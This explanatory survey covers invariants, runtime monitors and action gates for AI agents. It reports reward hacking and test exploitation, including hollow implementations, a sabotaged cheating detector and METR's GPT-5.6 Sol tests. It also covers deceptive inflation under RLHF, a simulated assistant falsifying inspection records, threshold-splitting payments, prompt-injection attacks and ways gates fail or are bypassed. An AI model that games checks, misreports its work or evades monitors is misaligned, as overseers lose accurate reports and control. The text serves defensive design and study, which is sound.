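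Finding the split that adds the least detail is computationally hard, so Clarke and colleagues use an approximation. They applied the method to a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code. Two other versions of the checking software had been unable to verify the design, but this method found a subtle error after three refinements. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a way to derive new predicates from the failed replay. For probabilistic models, *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that one round of refinement may have to split several abstract states.

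This loop starts with a model that allows too much behaviour (an over-approximation) and removes false alarms by checking them against a more detailed model. If the detailed model does not represent backups, no replay can reveal that a backup was missing.

### Counterexamples from outside the model

When a model omits a harm, a counterexample can come only from the real world. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof covers a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. It describes ModelPlex, a method that derives runtime monitors from a verified model. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies ModelPlex to robots. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced the new measurements from the previous ones. If it couldn't, the model is wrong, and the robot can switch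 to a safe fallback before anyone gets hurt. But the monitor can detect a mismatch only in quantities that it measures.

People can supply counterexamples that no sensor would. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that experts wrote for agents and recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A counterexample is an unsafe run that the rules miss or a safe run that they flag. Software looks for the simplest combination of existing predicates that separates the missed runs from the false alarms, and uses it to propose rule changes.

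The original rules made both kinds of error shown in the table of deletions. For agents that execute code, they raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe run. For simulated household robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. After refinement, the code rules raised two false alarms and missed no unsafe runs, while the household rules raised four and missed three. The household counts cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so they are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on new runs. In a separate test on tasks the software had not learned from, the household rules caught 89% of unsafe runs, and 80% of their alarms were correct.

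AutoSpec can only combine the 16 to 24 predicates that engineers have already written for each domain. Ma and colleagues note that the counterexamples left over at the end show where a new predicate would help, but someone still has to work out what that predicate is. They also suggest adding runs in which testers attack the agent. Such runs could be especially useful if capable agents tend to move towards states the model leaves out.

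Until engineers find the missing variable, they can mark the abstract states that probably include both safe and hazardous real-world states. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a driving agent that can't distinguish an ambulance from other traffic. The agent should pull over for an ambulance and drive at the speed limit otherwise, so retraining it on either behavior would make it wrong in the other case. The paper's method instead trains a separate model to predict which states are likely to be blind spots.

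Adding a predicate in response to the logs also affects the risk bound, because the proof assumes that the engineers did not choose the predicates using the data from which they calculate the bound. Baheri and Wei therefore recommend separate logs for developing the predicates and for calculating the bound. If the old logs don't include a variable that the new predicate needs, the firm has to collect new logs for both purposes.

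## Satisfying an invariant literally while defeating its purpose

A missing variable can let harm through by accident, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file because nobody recorded whether it had a backup. The risk is greater if the agent's search for a good result leads it towards the states that the invariant wrongly permits. Literal satisfaction means keeping an invariant true as written while the harm that its designer wanted to prevent occurs. If P is the set of states the invariant permits and H is the set of harmful states, then

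gap = P ∩ H.

Suppose the payroll invariant requires at least 80,000 in cash. A firm that has 85,000 but must repay a loan of 30,000 on the morning of payday satisfies the invariant, yet it will have only 55,000 left for payroll. The same problem arises when the designer permits an abstract state that covers both safe and harmful real-world states, because the harmful ones also satisfy the invariant. A monitor that evaluates the invariant perfectly returns "satisfied" in all of these cases.

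### How a search for high scores reaches the gap

If an agent picked permitted states at random, it would end up in the gap as often as the gap's share of those states. Agents that try to get a high score don't pick at random. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model the search with a formula called the Boltzmann optimiser:

Pr(x) = p(x) e^(k g(x)) / Σ_y p(y) e^(k g(y)).

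Here p(x) is the probability of state x without any optimisation, g(x) is the agent's score for that state, and k is the strength of the optimisation. When k is 0, the formula returns p(x). As k grows, the probability concentrates on the states with the highest scores. The formula has no term for harm or an intent to deceive.

In their example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction. People would like both trains to go straight, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's scores match people's values in three of the four states, but it gives the crash the highest score. If all four states start out equally likely, the formula gives these probabilities:

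| State | Value to people | Agent's score | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 23% | 4% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 31% | 70% |

Search makes a harmful state more likely only if that state scores well. If the agent scored the crash at 0.6, the probability of the crash at k = 10 would be about 4%. Harmful states often score well because avoiding harm tends to take time or money that the agent could spend on its task.

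Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a single wrongly scored state can be enough for strong optimisation to lead to the worst outcome. The proof shows that such an error is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it. They favour designs that limit optimisation, such as Taylor's 2016 quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans lie in the gap and have the highest scores. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan ends up in the gap every time. An agent that picks at random from the top 100 does so 10% of the time, and one that picks at random from all 1,000 does so 1% of the time.

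### Three routes to literal satisfaction

**Harm moves to an unmeasured variable.** To avoid losing data when a disk fills up, a firm requires every server on a list to keep its disk less than 90% full. An agent moves files to an older machine that isn't on the list. Every listed server now meets the limit, but the older machine's disk fills up and the firm loses data anyway.

**An agent splits an action into parts that each fall under a threshold.** A firm requires a manager's approval for any payment over 10,000, so that someone checks large purchases. If the firm owes a supplier 45,000, a single payment would need approval, but five payments of 9,000 would not. The agent might split the payment only because it is following the supplier's instalment plan, with no intention of avoiding the manager.

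A monitor that reads only the amounts can't distinguish this purchase from five unrelated invoices of 9,000, which the firm pays without approval. To tell them apart, it would need a record of which payments belong to the same purchase so that it could add them up. The payroll invariant avoids this weakness, but an invariant whose limit resets each period, such as a limit on belief shift per session, does not.

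An employee would probably realise that the manager wants to see the whole purchase. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares flawed reward functions to contracts that don't cover every situation. People fill those gaps partly by weighing whether their community would consider an action wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems will need to do the same.

An assistant can satisfy an invariant by changing a record without improving the process it describes. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an assistant that handles building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed all its inspections, but according to the source records it still needs a second fire-safety inspection. The assistant reads the source records, but after a simulated user presses it to keep things moving because the occupancy deadline is close, it records that all inspections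 passed and closes the permit. A monitor that checks only whether the permit is closed before people move in would return "satisfied", although the building is no safer than before.

This is one constructed case. Across all the scenarios, language-model judges rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe, but the scenarios cover 16 kinds of risk and deliberately put the agents under pressure, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents satisfy an invariant literally while defeating its purpose.

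### Objectives that omit something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first released in 2020, study what happens when an agent optimises an objective that leaves out some of what people value. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up.
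- The agent's objective rewards only some of the attributes.
- The agent keeps optimising until its score is as high as the limits allow, or as close to that as it can get.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

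| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps because the rewarded attributes were low. After the midway point, the score keeps rising while total value falls, and people end up worse off than they started.

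Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That alone doesn't make the final state a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The proof that the loss can be arbitrarily large uses two more conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

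They also describe two repairs. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the objective scores the others as people would, any increase in the agent's score is a real gain for people. Alternatively, people can keep changing the objective so that it rewards whatever they currently care about most relative to the resources it takes. In the example, they would change the objective around the midway point. This second repair works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing the objective.

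### How far the result applies

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that lower limits can prevent the loss. In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that optimises only happiness ends with about 4.25 happiness and 0 beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

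Neth also finds the added condition on states too strict. It excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although optimising the wrong objective can do harm under those measures too.

On the forum LessWrong, vojtakovarik objects to the assumption that raising any attribute always uses up resources. If two neighbours each drop a plan to burn down the other's house, they save effort and both end up better off. The model rules out such improvements by assumption, and its conclusion that an agent can gain only by making people worse off follows from that. A commenter replies that better outcomes do require more resources, because they take energy, but concedes that the amount needed rises slowly enough to leave plenty of room for improvements that benefit everyone.

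This objection limits when the result applies. An agent that cancels an unused subscription saves the firm money without harming anyone. The model fits the agent's situation better once the agent has run out of such easy savings.

An objective can also go wrong without omitting anything. Cross and colleagues give a condition under which an objective that depends on every attribute can still lead to a catastrophe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that reward a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step and repeatedly collecting a small reward. Similarly, an agent rewarded for holding cash might never spend it on what the firm needs.

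### Evaluators who see only the log

Many AI systems learn their objective from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, software infers a score from their choices, and training adjusts the system to raise it. If people see only part of what the system did, their choices reflect how good its work looks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what training then rewards.

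In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log file. The agent can stop after the driver, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with error messages switched off. The outcomes have these values to the evaluator:

- CUDA works: 11
- The agent stops after the driver: 1
- The installation fails and the log shows the error: −4
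- The installation fails and the log doesn't show the error: −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes hidden errors

A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the driver. Let q be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing this log. The log then appears to be worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4 − r) = 1 − q(5 + r).

A visible failure appears to be worth −4, so hiding the error looks better whenever q < 5/(5 + r). If r = 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator can strongly suspect that the agent hides errors and still reward it for doing so. Suppose the installation works half the time, r = 1 and q = 50%:

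| Behaviour | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours the agent that hides errors, although normal logging is better for the evaluator. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference behaviour, it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more on average and also looks better overall. Here the reference is normal logging. The evaluator never overestimates results under normal logging, but overestimates them by 1.5 on average when the agent hides errors. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

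An evaluator that is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and q = 90%. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 but appears to be worth −4.4, because the evaluator assumes the agent is hiding a failure. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, but it looks better than stopping, so training favours it. This is overjustification, in which the agent gets the evaluator to underestimate it less but achieves a worse actual result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor proving that last week's work got done and has no time left to plan the next steps.

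"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the best behaviour according to RLHF is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that evaluators tend to prefer whatever they believe is more valuable.

One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the training method. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, this led to the best behaviour in three. It failed in the case from the table because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so how much the evaluator values each outcome can't be inferred from the comparisons. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons left the values unclear there too.

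*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler change for cases where the evaluator just lacks information, which is to have the software that infers the score read only what the evaluator saw. The software then can't link the evaluator's approval to details the evaluator never knew about.

Training language models on outcomes alone can strongly reward hidden behaviour. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models search questions and a forbidden tool that could supply the correct answers. Each model used the tool on less than 1% of questions before training, and on more than 99% after training that rewarded only correct answers. But the effect depended on the task. In a role-playing test, the same kind of training lowered one model's deception rate from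 69% to 31%.

### Models that exploit tests

Software often satisfies an invariant only literally when the invariant is about tests, because "all tests pass" is easy to check and often stands in for "the program works". *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) discusses a set of recorded runs that includes 2,243 "hollow implementations", which pass the automatic check without doing the work. It also describes the reverse problem, in which a model writes tests that run every line of a program but don't test its logic. The count of 2,243 alone doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

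Li and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and others in which a model had to build a detector for this kind of cheating. It wrote one that looked credible but was designed to miss subtle cases.

A model that exploits its tests can also make its abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any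 other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

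METR considers none of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The wording of the tasks and prompts may also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

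### When an invariant is only a constraint

The models above concern objectives, whereas an invariant is a constraint. An agent gains nothing by exceeding what an invariant requires, so there is much less pressure to satisfy it in a harmful way as long as it doesn't limit what the agent can achieve.

Suppose an agent's task is to pay as much as possible of the 50,000 a firm owes its suppliers, under an invariant that at least 80,000 stays in cash for wages. If the account holds 200,000, the agent pays the full 50,000 and 150,000 remains, as it would without the invariant.

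If the account holds only 100,000, the agent reaches the limit after paying 20,000. The constraint is now binding, meaning the agent could do better at its task if the limit were lower. A loan of 30,000 would let it pay the other 30,000 and still have exactly 80,000 in cash. If the loan falls due just before the wages, staff go unpaid, even though the invariant held when the agent made the payments.

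Economists measure this pressure by the shadow price of a constraint, the gain from loosening it by one unit. With 200,000 in the account, the shadow price is zero. With 100,000, every extra 1,000 of recorded cash lets the agent pay suppliers another 1,000, even if the firm is no richer.

Constraints can still improve outcomes considerably. In the recommendation example, adding invariants that keep diversity and well-being at 4 or above raises the agent's final total value from 14.1 to 19.7. Protecting only diversity still raises the total to 17.0, but well-being falls to zero. Protecting every omitted attribute requires a complete list of what people value, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult to produce.

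In both cases, the agent pushes each protected attribute down to exactly 4, which leaves no margin for error. If the measure of diversity reads 0.5 too high, actual diversity is 3.5.

A constraint can also become part of the objective if developers penalise violations during training. Li and colleagues did this with a fixed monitor, starting from models that had already learned to use the forbidden tool. Two of the three models kept using it for nearly every question, and the third used it for 37%. Li and colleagues explain that once an agent happens on a form of deception that the monitor misses, training reinforces it. When they trained the monitor alongside the agent, use of the tool fell to 0.0% for all three models. That monitor had access to the full record of the agent's actions, including every use of the tool.

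## Choosing better evidence and acting when doubt remains

Li and colleagues' monitor had a more complete record of the agent's actions than any firm has of its finances or its customers' beliefs, so a designer has to choose which missing evidence is worth getting. The designer must also decide whether the software releases the action, blocks it or asks a person if the verdict is still undecided.

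### Reading the database before a write

*Reason Less, Verify More* tests a form of verify-before-act on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. The booking tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without causing an error.

Four gates read the database before each write. They checked whether the customer could cancel, whether baggage charges were right, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers, and whether it had read the record first. The agents' success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with three times as many runs. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it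 correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one of 16 without. An unrepeated test with GPT-5.2 also showed a gain, from 61.2% to 71.6%.

The gates' rules could be wrong. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Even after a correct block, the agent may not find a permitted way to finish. In one task, the agent kept repeating blocked calls and failed all five runs. Nobody tested the gates on new tasks, where the gain might be smaller.

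These gates inherit any errors in the database, and they can't check rules that need judgement, such as a rule that customers must have a good enough reason for cancelling.

### Rules compiled from a written policy

Writing gates by hand takes time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model to propose rules from a written policy. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects rules that could never work. For example, one proposed rule required customers to authenticate but also blocked the tools that authenticate them. During a run, the gate uses facts from tool results and the user's messages, never the agent's own claims.

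Yu and colleagues scored the results with a separate set of handwritten reference rules. The share of executed writes that broke these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. Part of the airline improvement came from the agent making only a third as many writes, though it completed at least as many tasks.

In a replay of calls made by unprotected agents, the compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the reference rules refused, and 153 of 190 retail calls. The compiler had missed some policy clauses, such as a limit on where refunds may go. The gate permits whatever a missed clause forbids, and the omission does not appear in its log of blocked calls. The reference rules also cover only part of the written policies, so these shares may overstate how much of the policies the compiled rules cover.

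NOMOS is proprietary, so outsiders can't run the gate to check the results, although Yu and colleagues publish the compiled rules. The gate also governs only tool calls, not what an agent says. In a set of travel tasks, five attacks succeeded despite the gate, and four of them needed only a recommendation in the agent's reply. Such a gate can't enforce an invariant about customers' beliefs if the agent influences those beliefs through conversation.

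### Recording where data came from

Reading a database doesn't help if it lacks the variable that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so checking them wouldn't reveal the violation.

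To detect the violation, the monitor needs the file's lineage, a record of the data that went into it. Hossain and colleagues' software gives each new file the lineage of every input the agent used. In tests, their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Using it as a gate reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Lineage records which data may have contributed to a file, but not how much of that data the file still contains. A file of totals is also derived from raw rows, so the monitor needs a record of how the agent produced it. Lineage also omits anything that moves outside the monitored tools, such as text that a colleague pastes in by hand.

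The wording of a rule determines what happens when a record is missing. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules in Datalog, a database query language that treats any fact it can't derive as false. One rule blocks an external message if it depends on both an untrusted document and sensitive data. If nobody has labelled the data as sensitive, the rule doesn't apply and the message may go out. Another rule blocks a protected call unless an approval is recorded, so a missing record stops the call. For the same reason, "send only files labelled public" is safer than "do not send files labelled secret", though it also blocks harmless files that nobody has labelled.

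### Keeping running totals

The agent that split a purchase of 45,000 into five payments of 9,000 stayed under a limit of 10,000 per payment. Suppose the firm instead requires approval once payments to one supplier exceed 10,000 within 30 days. The first payment passes, but the second would bring the total to 18,000, so the monitor holds it. The monitor will also hold the second payment when two unrelated invoices for 6,000 from the same supplier fall due within 30 days.

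This problem arose in one of Yu and colleagues' tests. The user had only asked a question, but the agent followed a planted instruction and sent $40,000 in four instalments. The gate permitted each one because the recipient already appeared in the account's history. A cumulative limit of $10,000 per recipient would have held all but the first.

A total is accurate only if the list of payments behind it is. When several agents share a budget, each could spend the same money. *Concordat* (2026) prevents this by reducing an agent's allowance by whatever amount it gives to another agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 10,000 could have given another agent −5,000 and ended up with 15,000.

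*Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that software can stop an agent between calls once it has used up its budget, but can control the cost of a single call only approximately. A monthly limit per supplier still permits a purchase that the agent splits between two suppliers or two months.

### Holding an action until evidence arrives

Some evidence arrives late. In the earlier payroll example, the firm has 95,000 in the bank, and a manual payment of 20,000 posts two days after a colleague orders it. On Tuesday, the monitor can't tell whether the firm can afford to pay an invoice of 9,000. If the invoice can wait until Thursday evening, the posted balance will show whether the firm can pay it.

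*SecureGARD* (2026) defines a separate "waiting" verdict for when a required fact is missing but obtainable. The software records what is missing and lets the agent propose a limited action to get it. Without this verdict, an agent could mistakenly treat a request that needs one more check as forbidden.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes software between the agent and its tools that can permit, deny or defer a call. A deferred call waits where the agent can't change it, and is denied if no decision comes before it expires. Approval must apply to the exact request that is waiting. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a payment of 900 and send 9,000.

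The facts can also change while a request waits, so the software should check the state again before releasing the request. Waiting can cause harm too, for example, if the firm can claim a customer's prepayment only today.

### The four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves a guarantee for completed effects under four conditions: every effect passes through the gate, checks and effects happen one at a time, the gate rejects every unsafe effect, and the software applies every block, even when the gate fails.

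The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. Let L be the set of all sequences of effects that comply with the safety rule, including the empty sequence. Let u be the effects completed so far and x the effect the agent proposes. At the start, u is empty, so it is in L. If the gate blocks x, u doesn't change, so it stays in L. If the gate releases x, the conditions ensure that u followed by x is in L. The completed effects therefore comply with the rule after every step.

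A single call that bypasses the gate, an "unwrapped" call, breaks this argument even if the call itself is harmless. Suppose the firm has 95,000 and needs 80,000 for payroll, and the gate keeps its own running balance. A script pays 8,000 directly through the bank's interface. The remaining 87,000 still covers payroll, but the gate's balance stays at 95,000. When the agent then requests a payment of 9,000, the gate calculates that 86,000 will remain and releases the payment. The firm is left with 78,000, which is 2,000 short of payroll.

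Reading the bank's balance before each check would prevent this error if the balance already reflected the direct payment. It wouldn't help if the script paid 20,000, because that payment would break the invariant without reaching the gate. Keeping the bank credentials behind the gate, as Millstone and colleagues do with their tools' credentials, would protect the invariant better because no script could pay without going through the gate.

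### Blocked attempts and completed effects

A blocked payment leaves the firm's cash unchanged, but the attempt still belongs in the audit log. Ferrando shows the problem with a gate that doesn't distinguish attempted payments from completed ones. Suppose a monitor checks the rule "no one ever requests an unapproved payment". After one such request, the verdict is permanently "violated", even if the gate blocked the payment. A gate that blocks payments whenever the verdict is "violated" would then stop every later payment, including approved ones.

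The gate should instead check whether the current payment is allowed, given the payments already made and the approvals in force. It can then block one request and release the next. Resetting the monitor after each block is unsafe because it may also erase records of approvals or their withdrawal. Running totals should include completed and pending payments but leave out blocked ones, which would otherwise use up the supplier's limit.

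Tests can also count attempts as effects. In a set of messaging tasks, the benchmark counted 11 attacks as successful although Yu and colleagues' gate had blocked every malicious call in them. The benchmark scored the calls the agent issued, not the final state.

Attempts do matter for consent. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts a customer's booking confirmation for only one attempt, even if that attempt fails because of a formatting error. The agent must ask again before retrying, since the second request may differ from the one the customer approved.

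### The probability at which to block

Often a monitor can give only a probability p that an action will cause harm. Let H be the cost of the harm and B the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is cheaper on average if

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (H + B).

If the harm would cost 100,000 and a needless block costs 500, the firm should block a payment when the probability of harm is above 500 / 100,500, or about 0.5%. It should therefore block even a payment that is 99% likely to be harmless, because releasing it would cost 1,000 on average and blocking it would cost 495.

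Some gates use a very different threshold. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a call meets the policy. An answer counts against the call only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, which means it gives a problem a probability of at least 95%. By the formula above, this threshold would suit cases where a needless block is 19 times as bad as the harm.

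The system is mainly meant to help agents complete tasks correctly, and it first sends a flagged call back to the agent for revision. After two revisions, the software carries out the next proposal without checking it. That may be reasonable for a seat change, but not for a payment that could cost the firm its payroll. According to the paper, the probabilities also may not be calibrated, so a model that gives a probability of 5% may be right more or less than 5% of the time.

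### When the probability is itself uncertain

Suppose the designer thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The average risk is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.68%.

The average risk is above the threshold, so the firm should block the payment, even though the actual risk is most likely well below it. The expected cost depends on the average, and most of that average comes from the less likely but much higher value.

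A designer who can't assign such weights can use past cases to calculate an upper limit on the risk. If n comparable, independent payments caused no harm, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 3.0% after 100 harmless payments and 0.5% after about 600. The earlier payments may no longer be comparable if the firm updates its agent or an attacker starts targeting it.

The costs are uncertain too. If the harm could cost 1,000,000, the threshold falls to about 0.05%, and the firm would need roughly 6,000 harmless cases.

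### Asking a person

A gate can also refer an undecided case to a person, who may know something that no record contains. Hossain and colleagues tested how well people make such decisions by asking 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. The share was 32.5% with a full log of earlier events and 24.2% with an interface that linked the relevant events and described their combined effect, though the difference between the last two may be due to chance.

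The linked interface gave better evidence, but decisions took longer. The median time rose from 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33.2 seconds, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

The linked interface's error rates can be combined with the costs above to compare the three options. The table gives the average cost per payment, without the reviewer's time:

| Probability of harm | Release | Block | Ask a person |
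|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 500 | 73 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 500 | 95 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 498 | 191 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 495 | 312 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 450 | 2,480 |

Asking a person to review a payment costs least when the probability of harm is between about 0.09% and 1.7%. Below that range, the reviewer's needless rejections cost more than the harm the reviewer prevents. Above it, the reviewer lets too many harmful payments through, and the firm should block the payment without asking. These limits are illustrative because half the requests in the study were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in several hundred may check less carefully.

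### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a gate returns no usable verdict because it has crashed, run out of time or lost its data. A fail-open gate then lets the action proceed, while a fail-closed gate blocks it. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open so that a programming error doesn't block legitimate calls. Millstone and colleagues' software fails closed if it can't identify the agent, load the policy or evaluate the request. Hossain and colleagues report missing evidence as "unknown" instead of "violation", but their strictest setting blocks the action in either case.

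Failing open gives up Ferrando's guarantee, but it can still cost less on average. If one payment in 1,000 is harmful and the gate fails at random, releasing payments during a failure costs an average of 100 per payment, compared with about 500 for blocking them.

But an attacker may cause failures deliberately. If a malformed request can crash a fail-open gate, an attacker can send one to get a harmful payment through unchecked. With a fail-closed gate, the same request could stop all the firm's payments. Failing closed is also unsafe when the firm must act, for example to pay wages on Friday, and has no other way to do so. A designer can choose separately for each kind of action, for example by letting file reads fail open and making file deletions fail closed.

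### The costs of observing more

Simple checks in code add little delay. Ferrando measured about 0.3 milliseconds of overhead for the first monitor on a tool call and 0.9 milliseconds for eight, although these monitors did no real analysis. When Yu and colleagues replaced their gate with a language model that checked each write, runs took 74% longer and task success did not differ significantly. The checks also added 347 model calls over 250 runs.

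Observing more can also reduce privacy. A monitor that reads a whole report may catch a secret that a label misses, but it then has a copy of the secret. Ferrando therefore gives each monitor only the fields it needs, so the monitor that checks approvals never receives the report's text.

Millstone and colleagues remove protected data before it reaches the agent. They tested this with simulated business software and counted a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action took effect. The failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. In four cases, an agent that had never received a protected value reconstructed it from other information and included it in its answer.

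The biggest drawback can be that legitimate tasks fail. In Yu and colleagues' messaging tasks, the gate reduced success from 90.5% to 14.3% when there was no attack. Its rules let the agent write only to channels, people and links the user had named, but many legitimate tasks required the agent to find these by reading messages. In travel tasks, where users more often named the target, success fell only from 75% to 70%.

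Reviewers also tire of frequent prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful and clicked through familiar prompts.

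*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. They approved more of it over time, while the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a growing backlog. The higher approval rate doesn't prove that they missed more errors, since the code may have improved.

Each extra question to a reviewer may therefore make their other answers less reliable. If most of the firm's undecided cases arise because the monitor can't read pending payments, connecting it to the accounting software would settle many of them without a reviewer, whereas adding a second copy of the bank balance would not.
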